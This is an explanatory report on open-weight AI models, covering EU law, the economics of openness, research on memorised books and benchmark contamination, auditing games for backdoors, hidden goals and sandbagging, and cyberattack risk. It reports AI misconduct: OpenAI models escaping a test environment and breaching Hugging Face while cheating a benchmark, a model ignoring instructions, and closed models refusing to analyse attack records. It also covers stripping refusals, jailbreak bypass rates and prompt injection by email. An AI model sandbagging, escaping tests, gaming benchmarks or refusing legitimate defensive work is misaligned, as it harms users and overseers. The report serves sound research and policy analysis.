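The open source label has legal value in the European Union. The AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. It exempts developers from these duties if they release the model under a free and open source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They don't have to publish the training data to qualify, so the Act requires less than the Open Source AI Definition does.

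The exemption has limits, though. It doesn't apply to a model that poses systemic risk, and the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes such a risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. By the rule of six operations per token for each weight in use, K3, which uses 104 billion weights at a time, would cross that line after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 104 \times 10^{9}} \approx 16 \text{ trillion}$$

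tokens. DeepSeek trained the much smaller V3 on 14.8 trillion, so K3 may well be over the line. Its licence would probably disqualify it anyway, because large resellers need Moonshot's agreement.

The exemption also leaves two duties in place. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Wan and colleagues expect this summary to improve disclosure. Since August 2026, regulators have been able to fine companies for breaching either duty, so the strongest legal pressure to disclose data applies to open and closed models alike. But a summary won't let anyone search the data for a particular book or test question.

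The label has legal value, so people argue about who deserves it. The Open Source Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the organisation helped members of the European Parliament recognise and challenge openwashing. The AI Alliance's *Defining Open Source AI* warns that a single strict definition could give developers less reason to release their best models. The AI Alliance is an industry group whose members would benefit from a looser definition, but its worry is reasonable, and economists have studied it.

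### Opening just far enough

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how a developer would respond to a rule that rewards openness. In the paper, a developer makes a general model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The developer chooses how open to make the model, $\omega$, from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open). A regulator treats the model as open source if $\omega$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. Below $\theta$, the developer pays a penalty $p$, which can represent the cost of the paperwork that an exempt developer avoids.

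The developer's payoff is

$$(\epsilon\omega + \delta(1-\omega))\,\alpha_1 - \alpha_0\omega - c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega) - p\,[\omega<\theta]$$

The model's performance is $\alpha_0$ before the specialist adapts it and $\alpha_1$ afterwards, and better performance brings in more revenue. The developer receives a share $\delta$ of that revenue when the model is closed. Openness replaces this income with a gain in reputation, $\epsilon$. Better models cost more to open, partly because they require more safety work, while hosting costs, $c$, fall as users run the model themselves. The last term is the penalty, which applies only below the threshold.

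A specialist can improve an open model more cheaply. If it does what is best for itself, it raises performance to

$$\alpha_1 = \alpha_0 + \frac{\omega\,(1-\delta(1-\omega)-c\,\omega)}{2}$$

Suppose $\alpha_0$ is 1, the developer would get half the revenue from a closed model, $\epsilon$ is 0.15 and $c$ is 0.01. (Qiu and colleagues let the two firms bargain over the revenue, so fixing it at half is a simplification.)

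| Threshold | Penalty | Payoff if the developer just meets the threshold | Payoff if it stays closed | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.29 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.09 | Opens to exactly 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.09 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.12 | −0.11 | Doesn't release the model |

In the second row, the developer stops at the threshold because more openness would reduce its income without adding any legal benefit. The third row shows the outcome that the AI Alliance fears, in which a regulator raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and gets less openness because the developer gives up on qualifying.

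A smaller penalty is enough to make a developer open a weaker model. If $\alpha_0$ were only 0.1, the developer would have so little income to lose that a penalty of 0.01 would make it meet a threshold of 0.5. The specialist's payoff would almost triple, from 0.05 to 0.14. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators adjust their rules as models improve.

Most developers don't publish their data, and European law doesn't require them to do so for the exemption. This fits the prediction that they will stop at the threshold, but it is weak evidence because they were withholding data before the Act applied, for the reasons already given. K3's licence suggests that the exemption may be worth little to a successful developer. It includes conditions that probably disqualify the model, presumably because Moonshot expects to earn more from resellers than it would save on documentation.

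The theory also reduces openness to one number, although a developer can publish its weights and hide its data, or do the reverse, and a regulator might care about only one of them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They also leave out competition between developers and the safety risks of a release, either of which could change what a regulator should want.

### Is a partial release worth having?

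Widder, Whittaker and West made the best-known case against taking claims of openness at face value in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They accept that open releases can let people inspect, reuse and extend AI systems to some degree. But they argue that even the most open release does little to spread power, because a few large companies still control the computing power, much of the data and labour, and the routes to customers. In their view, companies use the good reputation of open source software to win favourable regulation, and profit when outsiders build on their products.

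Olmo supports their argument better than K3 does. Ai2 has published nearly everything about Olmo, so a lack of chips and money, not secrecy, stops other people from building a competitor to the leading models. More disclosure by Moonshot or Meta would help researchers, journalists and copyright holders, but it wouldn't give a university the means to train a model like Kimi.

People can still do useful things with an incomplete release. The Open Source Initiative, which has more reason than most to insist on the full definition, accepts that people can run and fine-tune a model with the weights alone. Norwegian researchers built a Norwegian model from Mistral's weights without needing its training data. Most developers would probably publish nothing if the only alternative were to publish everything.

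Both sides can be right, since the critique is mainly about power and the reply is about usefulness. They conflict over the label "open source". If a developer can use it after publishing only weights, it has less reason to publish anything more. A graded score reduces this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* scores a model's availability separately from the disclosure of its data. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 67 to Olmo's 89, so Nvidia gets credit for the data it has published and can still raise its score by publishing the rest.

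## Do downloadable weights help researchers understand a model?

Published weights let outsiders experiment on a model even when its developer discloses very little about it. Researchers have used open weights to find things that developers hadn't announced, including whole books stored inside a model. But they have learned much more by running models than by reading the weights, and they can't answer some questions without the training data.

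### Why nobody can read weights like code

In the computer game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. A programmer could write a line of code that moves the paddle to where the ball will land, and another programmer could find that line and check it. A neural network trained to play the game has no such line. Its strategy depends on thousands of numbers acting together, few of which mean anything alone.

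In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) compared a network whose weights were written directly by an AI model with networks produced by ordinary training. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout. Astra planned a strategy and set only about 4% of the weights, leaving the rest at zero. Two AI models then translated the network back into a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Ordinary training sets nearly all of the weights, mostly to small values, and the resulting networks are much harder to read. When the researchers trained networks on three new games, Astra could identify from the weights where objects appeared on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked.

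Kimi K3 has about 137 million times as many weights as that Breakout network.

AI models can still get some information from the weights of small language models. In the same study, Astra picked out a model trained on poisoned data all ten times it tried. It also picked out a malicious adapter (a small set of weights added to an existing model) in 23 of 32 cases. But it never described the malicious behaviour or found what triggered it.

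Bulut (2026) tested this on many more models in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Bulut fine-tuned copies of a very small Google model so that a trigger phrase made them write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A script compared each copy's weights with the original's and listed the words that the changes affected most. An AI model read the list and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored copies, but only 7 of 320 clean ones. However, it flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, and none of 12 copies whose backdoor changed only one character of the address.

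Running the models worked better. Bulut ran the original and the altered model on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that were more probable in the altered model. Given this list, the same AI model flagged 46 of the 47 copies and 41 of the 48 adapters. Both methods need the original model for comparison, which an outsider may not have.

### What researchers can do with their own copy

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone who runs the model from downloaded weights can record these activations.

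They can also change them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, recorded activations from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B while it processed pairs of honest and dishonest responses. The difference between the two gave them a direction, $v$, which they added to the model's activations, $h$, in later conversations:

$$h' = h + v$$

Researchers hoped that steering one model would make it more honest about its faults, but it often admitted to faults it didn't have. A change in behaviour after this kind of steering therefore doesn't necessarily reveal something about the original model.

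Researchers who have a model's weights can also retrain it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the researchers don't know its trigger. The method worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it properly with other methods.

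A fixed copy of a model also makes experiments easier to repeat. Bulut used a commercial model to read the evidence and warns that the provider can change the model, which limits exact repetition. Goworek and colleagues couldn't fully test GPT-5.2 because its API dropped most of their requests after 40 minutes to two hours.

### The books inside Llama

Authors who sue AI companies often say that models contain copies of their books, while the companies say that models contain only statistical patterns. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested these claims on 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

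$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, $p$ is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. That is very high for prose, where many different words could usually come next. They repeated the test every ten characters through each book.

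Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table gives the share of two books covered by passages with a probability of at least 1%:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
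| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books that includes both titles. *Sandman Slim*'s author was suing Meta, so the low figures in the last column help Meta's defense.

Cooper and colleagues then prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a simple program to add chapter headings whenever the model stopped. The model reproduced the whole 304-page Harry Potter book almost word for word. The copy scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

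To check whether a good model could have guessed such passages without having seen them, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after Meta had trained Llama. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability below one in a quadrillion. Llama is therefore very unlikely to have produced the Harry Potter text by chance.

The study needed the weights because it measured how likely the model was to produce passages the researchers had chosen. With an API that returned only answers, someone would have to send 1,000 requests, on average, to see a passage with a probability of 0.1%. *The Great Gatsby* alone has roughly 27,000 overlapping passages, so testing it this way would take about 27 million requests.

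Cooper and colleagues could check their method because they knew that Llama had learned from Books3 and couldn't have learned from later books. They then applied it to models whose training data DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google hadn't disclosed, and concluded that these models had also learned from at least parts of some of the same books. Researchers can therefore use weights to learn some of what a developer leaves out of its documentation.

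Copyright risk gives developers a reason not to publish a model's weights. If a court decided that a model was itself a copy of the books it had memorised, every download might count as another copy. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, but they think copyright law may have that effect.

### Had Qwen seen the mathematics tests?

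Developers often improve a model's mathematical ability by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. In 2025, several researchers found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on standard tests even when the rewards were random. The same training did little for Llama.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considered two explanations. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any further training helped it, or its earlier training data might have included the test questions, in which case the further training only helped it recall the answers.

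They first gave the models the beginning of each question in MATH-500, a widely used test with 500 problems. From the first 60% of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 273 problems, compared with 19 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also correctly answered 268 of the incomplete questions, and Llama 12. In one case, a Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", wrote out the rest of the question and solved it.

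Qwen did not complete the wording of any question on a newer test. It completed 20% of the questions from a 2024 mathematics competition and none from the 2025 competition. A difference in difficulty could explain why a model solves fewer problems, but it would not explain why the model can no longer guess their wording.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and retrained Qwen on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. This is good evidence against the first explanation, because if Qwen's general ability had been enough for random rewards to work, they should have helped on the new problems too.

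The researchers might have done part of this work through an API that let users continue raw text, but they needed the weights to retrain the model with rewards they chose. The weights didn't let them search Alibaba's training data for the test questions. Their evidence that Qwen was trained on many of these questions is strong but indirect, and it can't establish where Alibaba got them or whether anyone there knew they were in the data.

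### Does looking inside help auditors?

Memorised text is fairly easy to look for because researchers know its wording. A fault that nobody has described is harder to find. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses about what was wrong. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone.

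The three best tools drew text from the model without examining its internals. One made the model continue a raw text, another made it write the user's next message, and the third made its answer begin with words the auditor had chosen. When a second AI model helped by writing many varied prompts, these tools raised the success rate to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Without that help, they were no better than ordinary conversation.

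Tools that used the model's activations had mixed results. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks activations into features, which people can often connect with a topic. Some of the models were secretly sceptical of AI regulation. In one of these, the agent found the scepticism in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because the features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about those subjects. But with help choosing the opening words of the model's answers, it succeeded in 15.

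Across the five tools that used activations, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly not to confess, these tools did three to four percentage points worse than conversation alone. The agent often followed false leads or failed to see what a useful clue meant.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues got similar results with models that hid a secret word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. Tools that used activations helped, but making the model begin its answer with a phrase like "My secret is:" worked better. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the usefulness of internal tools depended on what the researchers had planted in the model. All three internal tools helped an auditor find a racial bias, but steering made an age bias harder to find.

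Despite these results, researchers can do more with the weights than with an ordinary API. Cywiński and colleagues point out that standard access doesn't include some of the methods they count as external, such as making the model write the user's message. A closed developer can block these methods, but anyone with the weights can use them freely because they control everything the model reads.

Conversation is also a poor way to find a backdoor, because a test won't reveal it unless the prompt happens to contain the trigger. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found methods limited to inputs and outputs unreliable for detecting backdoors.

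### How much would the training data add?

In the best-known auditing game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of the four human teams found a hidden goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. We can't tell from that success rate alone whether the weights or the data helped more.

Later figures don't settle whether access to weights helps, either. Bulut cites an AI agent that could read the fine-tuning data and question the model, and caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes. In another study, two AI models that could inspect and run the weights caught 73% and 56% of backdoored models. These rates aren't directly comparable because the attacks differed, and so did how readily the auditors gave verdicts. The AI model that caught 73% gave no verdict on 102 of 103 unaltered models.

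Some AuditBench results suggest that access to the training data would have been very useful. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in half of their models using 40,000 invented documents that described those behaviours. An auditor who could read even a few of the documents would probably have identified the behaviour. One of the other models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent discovered this by making the model write users' messages, in which people kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. In effect, the agent had used the weights to recover a little of the training data.

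Real training data is much larger, and a developer may not know which part of it matters. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a search tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues at Ai2 built for this problem. The tool compares an answer from one of Ai2's Olmo models with all of that model's training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

The tool is fast because Ai2 sorted the text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words. Finding a phrase in a sorted list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons, since each comparison rules out half of what remains. The tool finds the longest phrases in the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the rarest and longest ones, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It then shows up to ten matching documents for each phrase. The process takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

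In one example, Olmo generated the statement that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user could open a web page in the training data that contained the same words. In another, Olmo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found one step of the calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data. If Alibaba had published Qwen's data, Wu and colleagues could have used such a tool to search it for the MATH-500 questions.

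A match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true. An AI judge gave the top document an average relevance of 1.82 out of 3, so the matches are often only loosely related to the answer. The tool can also miss a source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found it ineffective on longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

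### When a model hides what it can do

Full access to the weights may not be enough to expose a behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Another team spent 160 hours trying to identify those two by studying answers, changing prompts and examining activations.

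It judged only one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models.

The auditors then had another 80 hours in which they could also retrain the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still misjudged three of the five models. Retraining was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

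This was a hard test, because people had trained the models to fool the auditors. A fault that arises by accident might be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues also used only one team of auditors and a few models, so their results are better evidence that inspection can fail than of how often it does.

### Do the findings apply to closed models?

Most of these experiments used Llama, Gemma or Qwen models from 2024 and 2025, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Researchers choose them partly because they are much cheaper to run than a model like Kimi K3.

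Findings about one open-weight model don't always hold for another, even one of similar size. With 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B. On MATH-500, however, Qwen had memorised far more than Llama. Researchers have little reason to assume that Claude or GPT would resemble either. A method that works on several open models may still be worth trying on a closed one, but researchers would need to repeat the test there.

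Some abilities also appear first in closed models. When Goworek and colleagues asked models to write networks for Breakout, Astra's networks scored 457 on average, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's scored between 19 and 68. Researchers who want to know how a model writes a good network would need access to Astra's internals, which only OpenAI can grant.

### Private access for auditors

A closed developer can let selected outsiders examine a model without publishing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says auditors might need training data, source code, internal records, and versions of the model without its usual refusals, in addition to weights and activations. Most open-weight developers don't give anyone that much access. Auditors could also start before release, and the developer would not have to give every downloader the means to remove the model's safeguards.

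But auditors rarely get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says access to anything beyond inputs and outputs is highly limited and depends on the developer's discretion. Cywiński and colleagues say that before a model's release, outside auditors can generally only question it. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the investigator with full access is typically the model's owner, while a regulator who arrives after an incident typically sees only inputs and outputs.

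Developers have some good reasons for this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that keeping outsiders away before release minimises security risks and saves staff time. An auditor who holds a copy of the weights is another person they could be stolen from. The developer could reduce that risk by letting auditors run experiments on its own computers instead of giving them a copy.

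Private access is probably the better choice for examining the most capable models for dangerous abilities, if auditors get enough time and may publish what they find. It is much less suitable for questions a developer doesn't want asked. Meta was defending a lawsuit over its use of Books3 when Cooper and colleagues found the Harry Potter book inside Llama. The company would have had little reason to grant them private access, but they didn't need it because the weights were already public.

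## Do open releases make AI safer or more dangerous?

Downloadable models let Cooper and colleagues look for books inside Llama without needing Meta's permission, but they also let criminals misuse a model without needing its developer's. Tests in 2026 found that open-weight models can now carry out parts of serious cyberattacks and that their safeguards do little to prevent this. By early October, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that worried testers most. Open-weight models also help people who defend computer systems, and it is hard to measure whether attackers or defenders gain more.

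### What a developer can no longer do

If a closed developer notices a customer planning an attack, it can block the requests, close the account, improve its filters or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often undo. Researchers have found this training surprisingly easy to remove, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

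Some open-weight models are useful to attackers even with their safeguards in place. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. The testers also gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to attack a computer. They didn't mention a malicious purpose, and the model never refused. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who hosts it can remove the refusals.

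A model that refused to build any exploits would be less useful to defenders, who build them to check whether a flaw is dangerous. A developer can check who is asking if the model is closed, but not if users have downloaded it.

Closed developers' safeguards also fail sometimes. Artzi compares releasing a model openly to leaving a pistol on a table, and keeping it closed to locking the pistol in a cabinet. A determined person may break into the cabinet, but fewer people will try. He adds that when a model hacks into your system, it is useful to have a liable company to turn to.

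### How open models help defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios. Closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the records of the attack, so Hugging Face used open models on its own computers. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay from DeepLearning.AI, presents this as a clear example of how open models make defence easier.

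Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but the refusals it describes are easy to believe. Closed developers could fix much of the problem by giving verified security teams a version with fewer filters, though that wouldn't help a small hospital that is attacked before anyone has verified it.

Defenders can also use open models to find flaws before attackers do. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old. These figures come from a company promoting its own model. A flaw also stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it.

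A developer can give defenders a strong model without publishing it. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its closed Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Open weights mainly help defenders who are left out of such programmes.

Supporters of open models also worry that a few companies or governments could control the most powerful AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. Artzi adds that a variety of models may prevent AI from settling into a single way of thinking. Nobody has a good way to weigh these benefits against a given number of cyberattacks, so people who agree about the technical evidence can still disagree about whether to publish a model.

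### Is a model like open source software?

Supporters often compare open models to Linux, an open source operating system with a large community that finds and fixes its flaws. An Nvidia executive told Axios that open development "produces stronger defense." Nvidia profits from open models, but its claim has held up well for ordinary software. Whether it holds for AI depends on who finds the flaws, who can fix them and who wants them fixed.

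Many people can look for faults in an open-weight model by running it, though they may miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances. Fixing a fault is harder still. A Linux programmer can change a few lines of code and ask others to check them, but fixing a model usually requires further training, which can change its behaviour in other situations.

Open models differ most from software after the developer has published a fix. In both cases, old copies remain until their owners replace them. The owner of an outdated program has a reason to update, because they are usually the person an attacker would harm, but the owner of an outdated model may be the attacker. Suppose 10,000 people download a model that helps with cyberattacks, and all but ten replace it with a safer version. If those ten are criminals, they can still use the old version for attacks.

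The comparison works better for faults that endanger the model's own user. Openness can make models safer against these faults because the developer and the user both want them fixed. For example, an attacker may hide instructions in an email so that an AI agent reading it sends the attacker private files. A company that runs such an agent would want to install a more resistant model. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model seemed to resist them for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as American closed models.

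### Marginal risk

A criminal who uses an open-weight model might have done the same harm without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, the extra risk it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{expected harm with the release} - \text{expected harm without it}$$

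Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would do what, and how the model would help.
2. Estimate how much of this harm would happen without open models.
3. Consider how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Researchers who find that a model gives dangerous instructions, but don't check whether a search engine gives the same ones, have skipped the second step. The fifth step matters because a release can change what defenders do. These invented figures show how much:

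| | Attacks tried | Would succeed without new defences | Share of those that defenders stop by using the model | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No release | 1,000 | 5% | None | 50 |
| Release, slow defenders | 2,000 | 6% | 20% | 96 |
| Release, quick defenders | 2,000 | 6% | 70% | 36 |

The marginal risk is 46 extra attacks if defenders are slow, but the release prevents 14 attacks if they are quick. If defenders stopped about 58% of the 120 attacks, the release would make no difference to the total.

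Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to two threats. They found considerable marginal risk from open image models that people use to make sexual images of others without consent, and thought it would be hard to defend against. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use AI too. That judgment needs rechecking, because the models of 2024 were far weaker at hacking than today's. Many of the paper's contributors were academics, who have their own interest in openness. Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research".

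### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI estimated marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the model themselves because they reasoned that a capable attacker would do so. They trained one version to do as well as possible on tasks related to biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another on security challenges in a programming environment. They then compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other developers' open-weight models.

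The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of capability in both fields. The retrained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than asking the finished model harmful questions and counting refusals. But OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, set the threshold and ran the tests itself. Its staff could try only the methods they knew in 2025, whereas an attacker can apply later methods to the same file.

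Comparing new models only with existing open-weight models can also hide a cumulative rise in risk. Each model may add little to the risk from the last, and every developer can cite the others' models to justify its own release. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 10%, the total would be $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times the original risk, though no single release had looked important. A developer could avoid this by also comparing the risk with that at a fixed date or in a world without open models, as Kapoor and colleagues' second step requires.

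### GLM-5.3 and the spread of exploits

All six steps apply to a current threat, the spread of AI that can build exploits. Suppose a moderately skilled criminal group wants to turn software flaws into working attacks. It could already hire experts or use AI. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security commentator Saxe writes that CrowdStrike and Google have documented attackers using AI to write malicious programs.

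Until August 2026, the open-weight models such a group could download had limited ability to build exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

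The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly defended networks.

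*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites K3's failure on the 41 flaws to suggest that people may be more alarmed about open-weight models than the threat warrants. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Criminals can't normally buy that version, so the score of 0 against 20 overstates the gap between what they can get from K3 and from a closed model. Z.ai also released a stronger model soon afterwards.

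According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments. In the company's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse than both at building exploits.

Others also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers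 say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. This is also a hazard to honest users.

#### Anthropic's report

The most alarming assessment came from Anthropic on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web-hosting company's blog, reports that the model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

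In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's release significantly increases what malicious people can do, but acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

The finding about capability matters more than the bypass figures, because no safeguard on a downloaded model can reliably keep that capability from an attacker. Even if GLM-5.3 had refused every time, skilled attackers could have removed the refusals. Better refusals would mainly have slowed down people who lacked the skill to remove them or who used a hosted copy.

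Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers or governments become wary of the Chinese model. Lawfare repeats a claim, from one unnamed source close to the Trump administration, that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. But CAISI had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The US government is a rival of China and Irregular is a security company, but Japan's institute has less obvious reason to exaggerate. Because all three agree with Anthropic's main finding, it is hard to dismiss as marketing.

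#### Has anyone used it for a serious attack?

Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for more American open models, replied to Anthropic on 6 October. According to Blanco, he argued that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Lambert is right that a test result isn't the same as harm, and the lack of known attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster.

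It is still weak evidence that no attacks happened. A developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model, and investigators who find malicious code often can't tell which model wrote it. Suppose criminals had used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks, and investigators had a 5% chance of identifying the model each time. The chance that they would identify it in none of them is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

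A month is also a short time for a criminal group to adopt a new tool and carry out an attack, and for someone to investigate it.

The July breach at Hugging Face is much better documented, and OpenAI's own models caused it. Nobody outside the company had downloaded them or removed their safeguards. Closed weights didn't prevent that harm, though they did leave a company responsible for it and able to change how it ran its tests. Kapoor and colleagues found the firmest evidence of harm from open models in the sexual images, which involve far weaker models than those in the cyber tests.

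#### Can defenders keep up?

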